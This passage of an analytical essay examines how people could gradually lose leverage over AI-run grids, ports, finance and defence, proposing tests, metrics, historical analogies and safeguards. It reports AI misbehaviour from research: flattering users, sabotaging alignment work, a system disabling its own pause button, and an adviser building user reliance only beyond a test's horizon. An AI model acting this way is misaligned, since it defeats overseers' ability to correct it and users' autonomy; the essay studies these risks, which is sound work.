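If the AI does what people ask, though, the system's direction depends on what they say they want, and they are relevant even if none of them holds a planning post. The argument therefore needs to assume, beyond its five premises, that whoever or whatever steers the system doesn't already act on people's wishes. This is why so much of the debate over gradual disempowerment is about alignment.

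But a delegate can't do much for someone who has nothing to bargain with. The workers with seven of the 21 board seats would still lose every vote in which the other 14 members united against them, even if brilliant AI delegates sat in their seats. Delegates help people make better use of the votes, money or leverage they have. If everyone gets an equally good delegate, those who start with more will probably stay ahead.

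### Fixing problems as they appear

A gradual loss of influence leaves time to notice and correct it, whereas a coup can be over before anyone can respond. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* therefore argues for leaving much of the work on the problem until later, when people will understand it better and have powerful AI to help. It also argues that AI is unlikely to stay half-aligned for long. Millions of AI systems, thinking more than 100 times as fast as people, could spend years improving alignment. They would either make real progress or be misaligned enough to sabotage the work, in which case the danger would be a more familiar kind of AI takeover.

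This is a good reason not to treat every early sign of lost influence as permanent. But somebody has to be able to make the correction, so the objection works only if premise 5 is false. People may also stop wanting to correct anything. The notes describe how this could happen in a world with about twenty leading AI companies and several rival blocs. Users prefer AIs that flatter them and play down distant risks, so companies sell more of those. People come to believe that it is fine for AIs to spend resources on their own projects, partly because the belief excuses what they are already doing. Those who disagree use AI less, start fewer companies and hold a shrinking share of the economy.

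There may also be less time than "gradual" suggests. In August, the most bullish AI Futures forecaster gave a 50% chance that AI could replace all human AI researchers before 2029. By November, Lifland and colleagues all thought this would probably happen in 2027. They may be wrong again, but institutions that need ten years to change a rule may not have that long.

### Permission and force

Premise 4 is easiest to defend if cooperation means work, which owners can automate. But systems also need people's permission. A company that wants to build a data centre needs a title to the land, a grid connection and courts that will enforce its contracts. If people stop granting these, they could seriously harm the company even if no human works for it. Critch's production web avoids part of this problem by adopting its own digital currencies, but a currency doesn't help much if a county refuses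 to connect the building to the grid.

Physical force backs up permission, and the people who supply it may be harder to replace than the argument assumes. Data centres and power lines stay in one place, where police officers and soldiers can reach them. Software has also advanced much faster than robots, so people might still do most of the policing and soldiering long after AI has taken over planning and office work.

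People who refuse to use force can change a country's direction too. In August 1991, senior Soviet officials tried to seize power from Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Officers of an elite KGB unit each faced a local decision, whether to obey an order to storm the Russian parliament building. They refused, and the coup collapsed within three days.

In the version of Critch's story where governments demand reports, some people ask officials to shut the production web down. The officials find no way to do it without a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them for food and housing. Force is good at disrupting a system, but people who depend on the system would also disrupt their own lives, so their threat to use force may not be credible.

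Automation would also reduce the number of people needed to use force. The Moscow plotters needed hundreds of armed men to obey them. With drones flown by software, they might have needed only a general and a few technicians. The few people who controlled the weapons would still matter, but an officer's refusal to obey would no longer stop them.

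## What lost leverage would look like, and how to measure it

Suppose the dockers at the imagined port go on strike for a week, and the port handles as many containers as usual. They have just found out that they have no leverage, but they probably lost it years earlier without noticing.

The argument that local action leaves humans irrelevant is largely about what would happen if people refused, objected or changed their minds. People can test much of that without waiting for a strike to fail.

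### Five tests

One test of leverage is whether people can reverse a decision before its effects are fixed. They need time to notice the decision, agree on a response and act. In the Iberian blackout, only 24 seconds passed between the first large loss of generation and the loss of the main lines to France, so nobody could have stepped in. By contrast, people have years to object to a planned power line before construction starts. People can also undo some effects afterwards, as exchanges did when they cancelled the most extreme trades of the Flash Crash, but they can't undo an air strike.

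One test of leverage is whether an override changes the overall result or only the route to it. An officer who rejects a target may simply get the next one on the list. In planning, this is easy to test. If villagers block a power line, planners can run their software with and without that line and compare the grids the region would have in 20 years. If the grids differ only in the path of one line, the villagers' refusal did not change the overall result.

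One way to measure human leverage is to estimate the losses if people stopped cooperating for a day, a week and two months, and to identify who would bear them. The first day's loss is a poor guide to later losses. If factories keep ten days of parts in stock, a one-week port strike costs them little and a three-week strike costs them a great deal. The Shapley value can turn the estimates into a share for each group. The losses give strikers leverage only if they reach someone who can give the strikers what they want.

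Two cyberattacks tested whether trained people can run a reduced service by hand. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and staff restored it within about six hours, largely by going to substations and operating the switches themselves. In June 2017, malware disabled the computers of the shipping company Maersk. Its chairman later said that, because staff improvised, volumes fell by only 20% during the ten days it took to rebuild the network. In both cases the equipment still had controls that people could use, and enough of the staff knew how to use them. Regular drills would show whether both remain true.

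One way to measure people's leverage over a system is to ask who can change its goals and when they last did so. In April 2023, for example, Germany shut its last nuclear reactors, which changed what its grid had to be built for. A power that nobody has used for 30 years may still work, or its holders may no longer have the staff and data to use it. The best evidence that they can still use it is a change that went ahead even though whoever ran the system opposed it.

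In the table below, rows marked "2026" describe the present, and rows marked "Imagined" describe a future in which people have lost their leverage. Nobody has measured what happens to any of these systems during a full week without human cooperation, so the 2026 answers to that question are estimates.

| Test | Status | Electricity | Shipping | Finance | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal in time | 2026 | A planned line, yes; a voltage collapse, no | US East Coast dockers can delay most new machines | Exchanges can halt trading and cancel some trades | A target, until the strike |
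| | *Imagined* | Construction starts before any official sees the plan | Terminals install new machines before anyone can object | Trades become final within milliseconds | Weapons strike before an officer sees the target |
| Effect of an override | 2026 | None on frequency; sometimes a different grid | A captain's refusal delays one ship | A saver's sale does almost nothing; a large fund's vote can change a board | Usually a different target |
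| | *Imagined* | Software always finds an equally good route | The cargo leaves on another ship within the hour | Companies follow the same plans whoever wins the vote | The same target returns the next day |
| A week without people | 2026 | Supply probably continues at first, but faults go unrepaired | Most ports stop or slow badly | Programs could trade until something failed | Few ships or aircraft could operate |
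| | *Imagined* | Machines repair the lines | Ports handle their usual cargo | Trading and lending continue as normal | Patrols and strikes continue |
| Service by hand | 2026 | In part | In most ports | Only a fraction of today's trading | Yes, but more slowly |
| | *Imagined* | Nobody knows how to switch by hand | Cranes have no controls for people | Nobody can work out who owns what | No trained crews remain |
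| Changing the goals | 2026 | Governments and regulators; Germany did in 2023 | Owners, and US dockers through their 2025 contract | Shareholders, mostly through fund managers; Exxon's board changed in 2021 | Elected leaders; the US president went to war in February |
| | *Imagined* | A ministry has the right but can no longer check the plans | The contract has lapsed and a strike costs nothing | Shareholders vote, but nothing changes | Parliament debates wars that software has already planned |

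In 2026, people do worst on these tests where events unfold within seconds, and best where a system still depends on their physical work. Results also vary by role, with a president or a fund manager doing much better than an officer or a saver.

### Empowerment, measured in bits

The best-known attempt to measure influence comes from research on robots and animals. In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) define empowerment as the most information an agent could send from its actions, through its surroundings, to its own senses. They wanted one measure that would cover money in a bank account, a chimpanzee's rank and the sugar around a bacterium, all of which give an agent more options.

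Let A be a person's action and S the state of the world afterwards. Then

empowerment = max [H(S) − H(S | A)]

where H is uncertainty, measured in bits. H(S) is how uncertain an observer would be about the outcome without knowing what the person did, and H(S | A) is how uncertain the observer would remain after finding out. The difference is how much her action determines the outcome. The maximum is over all the ways she might choose her actions, so the formula covers what she could do rather than what she usually does. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, emphasise this point, which makes the measure a natural fit for strategic relevance.

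If each action has one certain result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable results. Suppose the grid operator can connect a substation in four ways, and each gives a different local layout. She has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of local influence. Fifteen minutes later, the frequency of the continental grid is 50 hertz whichever layout she chose. With only one possible outcome, she has log₂ 1 = 0 bits of influence at that scale. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) likewise states that capacity is zero when every action leads to the same next state.

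The operator's score therefore depends on which parts of the future state count. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) includes a "sensor" in the definition to select them. Klyubin and colleagues count only what the agent can perceive. This makes sense for a robot, but not for measuring the operator's influence on direction, because she might change a 20-year plan without ever hearing about it. The sensor should read the plan instead. The time span matters too, because a choice that alters the grid only after ten years adds nothing to a score measured over a week.

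Small influences look even smaller when measured in bits. Suppose planners choose the coastal route for a power line 60% of the time if the operator argues for it and 40% of the time if she argues for the inland route. By the formula for voting power, her influence is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which most people would be glad to have over such a decision, but her empowerment is only 0.03 bits.

A bigger problem is that the measure counts disruption as well as steering. If one of the operator's four actions blacks out the region and the other three don't affect it, she can produce two distinguishable outcomes and so has 1 bit of influence, the same as someone who can choose between two 20-year plans for the grid.

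Trivial choices count as well. If residents choose one of eight colours for each of three pylons, there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible outcomes, or 9 bits. A vote on whether to build the power line at all has two, or 1 bit.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that measuring empowerment in this way can mislead a machine whose task is to empower someone. In its example, a person has one of four goals and three turns to act. One version of the machine lets her flip any of seven switches on each turn, all unrelated to her goals, and blocks every route to the goals. She has 9 bits of empowerment but can't get anything she wants. The other version freezes the switches but lets her reach any of the four goals. That gives her only 13 distinguishable histories, or about 3.7 bits, so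 a machine that maximised empowerment would choose the first version.

### Counting the goals people can reach

The obvious repair is to count goals instead of outcomes. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, do so in four steps:

1. List the goals a person might have.
2. For each goal, estimate the probability that she would reach it if she tried, given what she knows, the mistakes people make and how others behave.
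3. Square each probability, so that one reliable option counts for more than two unreliable ones, and add up the results.
4. Take the base-2 logarithm.

With four possible goals, the metric gives these values:

| Situation | Sum of squares | Power |
|---|---|---|
| She can reach whichever goal she chooses | 4 | 2 bits |
| She reaches her chosen goal half the time | 1 | 0 bits |
| The same goal comes about whatever she does | 1 | 0 bits |
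| Each goal comes about a quarter of the time whatever she does | 1/4 | −2 bits |

The two middle rows both have a score of zero, although the person in the second row has influence and the person in the third has none. That score therefore doesn't prove that someone has lost all influence, and one would have to look at the separate probabilities to find out.

Adding options can also lower the score beyond a certain point, because Heitzig and Potham assume that people make more mistakes when they have more to compare. An officer with 4,000 targets to review would presumably be past that point.

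They also combine many people's scores in a way that protects those with the least power. If someone loses her last yes-or-no choice, no gain to a person who already has at least one such choice can make up for it. A simple average could rise while thirty owners gained power and everyone else lost it.

In one trial, a simulated robot and a human shared a small grid of squares, with a locked door between the human and her goal. The robot's task was to increase her power without being told her goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, open the door and get out of the way.

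This method is still very far from measuring anyone's power over a port. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive much of the formula from basic principles but leave large-scale testing to a companion paper. Someone also has to write the list of goals, and if it contains only pylon colours, the metric has the same problem as empowerment. The metric may also be safer to measure than to maximise. Heitzig and Potham's 2025 analysis found that a system trying to maximise it might disable its own pause button if it estimated that it was very helpful. The system would then fail the simplest of the five tests, which is whether people can still change its goals.

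### People who take the machine's advice

All these measures assume that a person's choices express what she wants. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied how that assumption can fail in conversations with Anthropic's Claude. It looked for cases where Claude encouraged false beliefs, where users let it make their moral judgements, and where users handed over personal decisions, for example by sending messages to a partner word for word as Claude wrote them.

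Software filtered out the clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work, from 1.5 million held during one week in December 2025. A Claude model then rated the potential for harm in the rest, from "none" to "severe". No person read the conversations. The ratings describe potential harm because a transcript rarely shows what the user did next.

| Finding | Share of conversations |
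|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | 0.076%, about 1 in 1,300 |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| The same, software development | Under 1% |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |

At 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000 conversations. The two rates of actual harm are probably too low, because someone who regrets sending a message may never tell the chatbot.

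In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why. The cause may be a change in Claude, in who rates it, or in how much users are willing to confide. Users rated these conversations more favorably than average, though much less favorably if they had acted on the advice and regretted it. A favorable rating therefore isn't good evidence that the advice was good for the user.

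The study covers one company's chatbot and treats each conversation separately, so it could miss dependence that builds up over months. In tests, over 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's rating, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

Sharma and colleagues also measure something different from leverage, which is whether people see their situation accurately and act on their own values within it. A prisoner could do both and still have no say over the prison. The paper distinguishes disempowerment from deference, since following someone's advice can be a sensible choice. It also distinguishes disempowerment from the loss of skills, so a sailor who has GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars is not disempowered by its definition. But that loss would matter a great deal for the test of running a service by hand.

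*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how advice could turn into lost power over many conversations. In each round, a person either follows an AI's advice or does what she would have done without it. The AI can also send messages that make her more likely to follow its advice in future. Her power is what she could still secure if the AI gave her the worst possible advice. If she follows its advice 70% of the time, a hostile adviser could spoil about 70% of her decisions, even if the actual adviser has been helpful so far.

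When an AI that seeks the user's approval builds reliance, it gives something up now and gains later. In Oberman's worked example, the AI's best strategy is to answer straightforwardly throughout a 15-round session, but to start building reliance if the session has 16 rounds. A safety test that stopped after 15 rounds would find nothing wrong. The model involves no real people. It also leaves out the possibility that users learn from the advice and make a better plan of their own, or that what they want changes.

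### Prosperity, consultation and few overrides

People who delegate wisely and people who have lost all their leverage may both be prosperous, attend plenty of consultations and rarely overrule the machines. The two cases look identical as long as people's goals match the system's, so a useful test needs situations where those goals conflict.

With prosperity, the thing to check is whether results change when people's wishes change. A warm room on a summer day doesn't prove that the thermostat works, but turning the dial would. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues offer a way to do this with records of what people wanted and what they got. Let p be how often people get what they were trying to get, and q how often they would get it by chance. The result reveals at least

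p × log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) × log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

bits about what they wanted. Suppose each resident of the region asks for one of ten improvements, and 90% get it. If the system delivers nine of the ten to everyone regardless of requests, p and q are both 0.9 and the formula gives 0. The residents are well off, but their success is no evidence of influence. If it usually delivers only one of the ten, q is 0.1 and the formula gives 2.5 bits, out of a possible 3.3.

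The records must include what people really wanted, and they rarely do. The number can also be high when a system reliably does the opposite of what people ask, so it is necessary to check that p is greater than q. A kind ruler who studied everyone's wishes would score well even if nobody could make him keep following them. Only the tests of refusing cooperation and changing the goals would reveal this.

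Consultation is easier to check. Before a hearing, the planners could deposit a sealed draft with an independent body, which would open it afterwards and compare it with the final version. A sealed draft would have helped show what difference Austin's residents made to their city's AI policy. If several rounds of strong objections change only the wording, the consultation isn't giving people influence. If the plan changes, someone should still ask whether the planners could have ignored the objections without consequences.

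A low number of overrides or a high approval rate doesn't show whether reviewers are paying attention, but planting errors in proposals can. Reviewers may also rarely object because they have learned that it achieves nothing. To test whether objections work, reviewers could reject a sample of sound proposals for a stated reason, such as wanting more spare capacity, and check whether proposals over the next few months include more of it. On a real grid, they would have to limit this test to small, reversible changes.

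A lack of strikes is just as ambiguous, since a union with great leverage may never need to strike. The employer's preparations as a contract nears its end are more revealing. A port that raises its pay offer or builds up stocks still needs its dockers, but one that does neither may not.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) consider delegation compatible with human agency as long as people can still revise the goals and take back authority. They warn that people could lose both abilities while remaining prosperous. They represent agency on a scale from 0 (no meaningful influence) to 1 (strong influence). The scale has no units or threshold, and nobody has used it to measure anything. It also doesn't specify how influence is spread, so a score of 0.6 could describe a democracy or a country with a few very powerful owners.

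Their more useful idea is to estimate separately how much influence people have now and how likely they are to keep it or get it back. A union that loses a strike during a recession may recover when trade picks up, while one facing cranes that have no manual controls probably won't. You can't tell these cases apart from one failed strike, so it helps to repeat the tests. The dockers' contract on the American East and Gulf Coasts expires in September 2030. Until then, annual estimates of what a week-long strike would cost would show whether the dockers were losing leverage while they still had some to bargain with.

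## Whether local self-government would be enough

Suppose the people of the imagined region no longer have any say in how the grid, the ports, the markets and the armed forces develop, but they still run their own schools, clinics, parks and courts, and they live well. Whether that is enough depends on what they have lost and how secure their remaining control is.

### Three ways to lose power

The philosopher Adam Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, separates three things that people could lose to AI.

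| Form | What happens to people | What AI would need |
|---|---|---|
| Domination | AI holds illegitimate power over them | Enough control of armies and economies to coerce people, and a reason to do it |
| Incapacitation | They can no longer build good daily lives | Usually, goals so large that AI takes what people live on or represses them |
| Disenfranchisement | Humanity has no influence over the shape of civilisation | Usually, goals that cover long periods and large scales, and the power to pursue them |

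The word "illegitimate" matters because some power over people is harmless. A good basketball coach tells the players what to do, but with their consent and for their benefit.

Disenfranchisement can happen without the other two. In Bales's example, people keep most of the Earth's resources and a flourishing society, while AI systems use the rest of the Milky Way to build a civilisation in which humans have no say. The AI systems may leave the Earth alone out of concern for people, or because people have weapons that make an attack too risky. The imagined region is in a similar position on a much smaller scale, since it has good schools but no say over the grid.

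Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment require extremely powerful AI, and that the arguments for expecting such AI are speculative. If AI controlled the main military and economic systems, it could plausibly dominate people in the sense of being able to coerce them. To actually coerce them, it would probably have to be strong enough to overpower them but weak enough to want their work or fear their resistance. Force would also have to serve it better than trade. Incapacitation doesn't require the AI to be this weak, since an AI with unlimited goals might take people's resources even if it had no use for their work.

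These thresholds are for AIs that seize power, and Bales mostly sets the gradual route aside. He grants in a footnote that many AIs with modest goals might together disenfranchise people without aiming to. One that minimises the cost of electricity and another that fills ships could be examples. So people might lose their say over a particular system to AIs much weaker than a takeover would require.

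### The princely states

Some communities have had local autonomy within a larger order they didn't direct. *Direct versus Indirect Colonial Rule in India* (Iyer, 2010) reports that in 1911, hereditary Indian rulers governed about 45% of the land in Britain's Indian empire and 23% of its people. These princes raised taxes, ran courts and built schools. In 1892, the princely state of Baroda made primary education compulsory, 28 years before the British passed a similar law in the nearby Central Provinces.

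India's princes could not make war or deal with foreign governments, and they needed British approval to settle disputes with one another. Treaties protected some princes' autonomy on paper. In 1800 the East India Company, which then ruled British India, declared it had "no manner of concern" with the subjects or servants of the ruler of Hyderabad, but by 1804 the British had pressed Hyderabad's ruler into accepting a particular chief minister. The Indian States Committee (1929), a British inquiry that recounts this episode, counted only 18 active interventions in the states over the previous ten years, but it was content to leave the decision to intervene to "the discretion of the Viceroy of the day". The British also claimed the right to settle any dispute between a state and themselves.

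India's princes were safer when the British needed them. Between 1848 and 1856, the governor-general annexed several states whose rulers had died without a natural heir. Then many princes helped the British suppress the mutiny of 1857, and Queen Victoria renounced further annexations the next year. The India Forum's *India's Princes, the Ingenious Rebels against the Crown* argues that the princes were not puppets, since they proved able to manipulate the system and resist the British. That is fair, but they were bargaining with a government that could remove them. Under Lord Curzon, viceroy from 1899 to 1905, 15 rulers abdicated under pressure or temporarily lost their powers.

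Ordinary people may have done better under the Indian princes than under the British. A simple comparison is misleading because the British tended to annex the best farmland, so Iyer used the deaths of rulers without heirs as a natural experiment. In 1981 and 1991, the share of villages with a road was about 20 percentage points lower where the British had ruled directly. Middle schools and health centres were also scarcer there. Using newer data, Iyer and Weir (2024), in *The Colonial Legacy in India*, found that these gaps had closed by 2001. They attribute this to Indian policies that aimed to equalise access. They also note that studies of other outcomes have mixed results, and some favour direct rule.

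Iyer suggests that princes governed better partly because the British could depose them for misrule. If so, the threat of removal may have helped their subjects. But the princes' local autonomy did not mean self-government for their subjects, who had little say. By 1929, only 30 of the 108 most important princes had set up legislative councils, and most of those councils could only advise.

### The Amish

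The Amish, a Christian group of about 400,000 people who nearly all live in the United States, govern much more of their own lives. Each church district of a few dozen families agrees on its own rules about cars, telephones, electricity and clothing. Most Amish children leave school after the eighth grade, at about 14.

The Amish do not decide what happens around them. When dairies began to require refrigerated tanks, many Amish farmers had to choose between cooling their milk with diesel engines and selling it at a lower price to be made into cheese. In Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, land has become so expensive that most Amish households no longer earn their living mainly from farming.

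Courts, legislatures and sympathetic outsiders protect what autonomy the Amish have. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the Supreme Court ruled that the state couldn't force Amish children to attend high school. A committee led by a Lutheran pastor organised the defence, since the Amish generally avoid lawsuits. Ten years later, the Court ruled unanimously that an Amish employer had to pay social security taxes for his workers. Congress later exempted Amish employers and workers who shared the faith, so that part of their autonomy depended on a decision by Congress.

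The Amish are good evidence that people can live well without steering the country around them. Their numbers double roughly every 20 years, and most of their young people choose to join the church. Few of them vote, but they have the right to, and they live among people who use the same courts and care about religious freedom for their own reasons.

### Small states among great powers

A small state has more formal power than a prince or a church district. In 1975 Iceland, with about 220,000 people, claimed sole control of fishing within 200 nautical miles of its coast. Britain sent warships to protect its trawlers. Iceland's coast guard cut the trawlers' nets, and its government threatened to close a NATO base that tracked Soviet submarines. Britain largely gave way in June 1976. Iceland could decide who fished in its waters because its allies needed the base, but it had very little say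 over whether the United States and the Soviet Union would fight a nuclear war.

Tuvalu, a Pacific country of about 10,000 people, has its own parliament and a seat at the United Nations. It emits almost no greenhouse gases, but other countries' emissions are raising the sea around its low islands. Under a treaty that took effect in 2024, Australia lets up to 280 Tuvaluans a year move there and promises to help if Tuvalu is attacked. In return, Tuvalu needs Australia's agreement before it makes security arrangements with anyone else.

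Local self-government protects daily life only as long as the larger system doesn't disrupt what daily life depends on, which in the imagined region includes electricity, food imports, savings and peace. Similarly, Tuvalu can govern itself democratically and still lose its land to rising seas.

### The kindly master

The philosopher Philip Pettit belongs to the republican tradition, which takes freedom to be the absence of domination. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* (2003), he describes someone whose welfare depends on another person's decisions, and who has no recourse against those decisions, as unfree even if the other person never interferes.

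A standard example is a slave whose kindly master leaves him alone. Over the years, the slave learns to read his master's moods and gets into trouble less and less. If freedom only meant that nobody interferes, he would be growing freer, which seems absurd. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's current entry, *Republicanism*, also quotes Joseph Priestley, who wrote in 1769 that a British parliament able to take one penny from the American colonists could take their last. In a passage quoted in *Digital Domination* (2025), Pettit writes that freedom requires open doors and also "that there be no doorkeeper who can close a door" with little or no penalty.

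Pettit accepts some forms of power over people. If Andrea gives Bob the key to her drinks cupboard and tells him to return it only at 24 hours' notice, he can refuse her a drink tonight. But he doesn't dominate her, because she set the terms and can end the arrangement. Likewise, an AI that ran the region's grid on terms the residents could change would not dominate them.

Since William Paley in 1785, critics have replied that republicans really want only security against interference. Pettit answers that slaves would still have a master even if he were so exceptionally kind that they were very secure.

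In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) tests the view by applying it to God. If a friendly superintelligence would make people unfree because they couldn't overthrow it, so would a perfectly good God. Yet many people who value freedom hope that such a God exists. According to Charles Sturt University's *Super-AI*, Luck concludes that a loss of freedom need not be bad under an agent that gives people as much freedom as possible. This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks domination is always bad. But the God in Luck's comparison is good by definition, whereas people would have to find out whether an AI was good, possibly too late.

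### Living well without a say

Most people already have almost no influence over large systems, and it's hard to believe that this ruins their lives. Someone with good friends, interesting work and a safe home may never think about the grid's 20-year plan. Chin and colleagues point out that humanity as a whole has no central authority and has never set itself explicit goals, so there was no central control to lose.

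People who gain a say over the larger system can also lose freedom in daily life. A colony might win independence from an empire that mostly ignored it, then elect a government that passes many more laws. Republican theorists would say its people have become freer. But if the new government regulated every detail of their lives, even by fair and predictable rules, many would miss being left alone.

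This is a strong argument that individuals can live well without steering anything, but it is weaker when applied to whole populations. A woman who never votes still lives under a government that has to answer to voters, so her comfortable life doesn't show how she would fare if nobody's vote counted. The Amish similarly benefit from courts that other Americans maintain.

Bales leaves open whether his disenfranchised but flourishing humans count as disempowered. He thinks the answer depends partly on whether the AI civilisation is morally good, and on whether people judge it before or after it exists. That seems right, since people might have good reason not to create a world in which humans have no say, but also good reason to respect the claims of AI systems with moral status once those systems exist.

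Pettit's objection also doesn't apply to every case of disenfranchisement. If people on Earth could reliably deter the AI systems in the rest of the galaxy, they would have no master, even though they would have no say over what happens there. The region's residents are in a worse position, because whoever runs the grid could switch off their hospital.

### Permission and security

Whether dependence wrongs people is a separate question from whether their autonomy will last. Pettit objects to living under a master even if the master is kind and will reliably stay that way. Independence doesn't guarantee lasting autonomy either, since Germany invaded Belgium in 1914 even though Belgium was independent.

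Autonomy that depends on a ruler's permission lasts only as long as the ruler wants to allow it. If the chance of a change of mind is 2% a year, the autonomy has a 36% chance of lasting 50 years and a 13% chance of lasting a century. If the chance is 0.1% a year, it has a 90% chance of lasting a century. So even a generous ruler offers poor long-term protection unless something also restrains that ruler's successors.

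Law, allies and leverage can all make autonomy harder to remove. Hyderabad had a treaty with the British, but they left in 1947, and the Indian army took the state within a week in September 1948. Other princes joined India and received annual payments guaranteed by the constitution. When the government tried to strip the princes of their status in 1970, the Supreme Court stopped it. Parliament ended the payments in 1971, but the government had to win a much larger majority to amend the constitution first.

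Allies can also reverse a loss they failed to prevent. Five great powers guaranteed Belgium's neutrality in 1839. Germany invaded anyway in 1914, but the guarantee helped bring Britain into the war, and Belgium regained its independence in 1918.

### Where the analogies fail

Each of these communities had something that people under advanced AI might lack. The British needed the princes' cooperation and NATO needed Iceland's base, but an automated system might need nothing from the region. Belgium and the Amish had human allies, while people facing AI might have to rely on other AI systems. Bales thinks such alliances are possible if several systems compete for power, but they would be less likely if the systems cooperated.

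The gap in ability between Britain and its colonies was also much smaller. Gandhi and Nehru both trained as barristers in London and could understand British policy and organise against it. Republicans usually want to end domination by reforming institutions, for example by limiting the powers of officials or replacing them. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that such reforms have nothing to fix if the domination comes from a gap in capability. A central bank can safely be independent partly because legislators understand enough of what it does to change its mandate. A right to overrule an AI would be worth much less if nobody could tell when to use it.

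In other respects, the comparisons make AI look worse than it may be. People can try to design AI that respects their autonomy, which the people of Hyderabad couldn't do with the East India Company. Empires also wanted taxes, soldiers and land. A very capable AI might have no use for human work and nothing to fear from people, which would remove two reasons to rule them. It might still use up things they need, much as emissions from countries that want nothing from Tuvalu are raising the sea around it.

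## Arrangements that keep human influence over direction

The argument that humans become irrelevant if they act only locally needs all five of its premises, so people can stay relevant by making one premise false and keeping it that way. Seven kinds of arrangement might do this. Some protect people's power to change a system's goals, while others protect only their role in the procedure.

| Arrangement | Premise it would defeat | What it protects by itself | Main cost |
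|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved powers over goals and expansion | No human body can change the goals | The power to change goals, while officials can afford to use it | Delay, and misuse by the few who hold the power |
| Deliberate slow points | No human body can change the goals | Participation | Speed |
| Local systems able to run alone | Refusing to cooperate costs the system little | The power to leave, and so to bargain over goals | Duplicate equipment, less help from neighbours |
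| Staff trained to operate by hand | Refusing to cooperate costs the system little | Participation, though it makes other powers usable | Wages and practice time |
| Human ownership and voting rights | Humans leave the posts that set goals | The power to change goals, for those with enough votes | Slower decisions, and influence that follows wealth |
| Federations of local bodies | The system absorbs local actions | The power to change goals, if members hold something the system needs | Long negotiations and holdouts |
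| AI delegates | Humans leave the posts that set goals | Participation | Reliance on whoever makes the delegates |

### Decisions that software may not make

A reserved power is a decision that the law leaves to people, whatever the software recommends. German electricity planning includes one. Grid companies calculate which high-voltage lines the country needs, but parliament decides by passing a law that lists them, and the government must submit a new draft at least every four years. After protests in Bavaria and elsewhere, parliament decided in 2015 that the largest new lines should normally run underground. The protesters changed a rule the planners had to follow, not just the route of one line. The change added billions of euros to the cost and helped delay the best-known line, SuedLink, from 2022 to 2028.

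Legislators could similarly reserve decisions about AI itself. The US Senate confirms the government's most senior officials but not its ordinary employees, who can each do only limited harm. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* points out that one AI system could eventually do the work of entire bureaucracies, and makes a case for extending Congress's check to such systems.

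Legislators who can vote on a finished plan but can't ask for a different one have little influence, like the officer who can only remove targets from a list. To use a reserved power over the grid, a parliament needs staff who can run the planning software with other goals, such as a higher price on emissions, and show what the region would then build.

### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

In June 2026, the US government showed how quickly a state can still stop an AI system. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an order to block all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order covered even the company's foreign employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic couldn't block only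 foreign nationals at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reported that Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day.

A US company had reportedly warned officials that researchers could get around the models' safeguards and use the models to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic replied that the flaws in the demonstration it saw were minor and that other public models could also find them.

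The order shows that a human institution can still stop such a system. Within hours, one cabinet secretary's letter took away a product that, by Anthropic's account, had reached hundreds of millions of people. But the order was a poor example of public control. The government published neither the order nor its reasons, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. S&P Global (2026) reported that no other agencies reviewed the decision, and that the official who runs export controls told a House committee they didn't have to. Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department had long advised companies that remote use of software wasn't an export. It also notes that one of Anthropic's customers has sued to overturn the order. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a law that sets out a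 fair and open process.

Switching a model off disrupts it without steering it, but the threat of a shutdown seems to have helped the government win a say in what companies release. Dockers get a say over new cranes in much the same way. DW reported that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, and OpenAI did so while Anthropic's models were still under the order. In August the administration reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for the most advanced models. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, describes the framework as voluntary in name only. The threat doesn't explain all of this, because the president had already ordered a voluntary scheme ten days before the shutdown.

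Most Americans can't see how their government uses this influence because the framework is still secret. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, points out that outsiders don't know which models it covers. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, describes a lawsuit to obtain the framework. The episode is therefore good evidence that a few humans still affect where AI is heading, but weak evidence that most people do.

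### Whether the power would survive dependence

The June shutdown caused fairly little disruption because customers could switch to Anthropic's older models or to a rival's. Shutting Fable down would have been much harder if hospitals and power grids had needed it to function. Even in this case, the government made an exception on 26 June, while Fable was still off, letting a group of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure use Mythos again.

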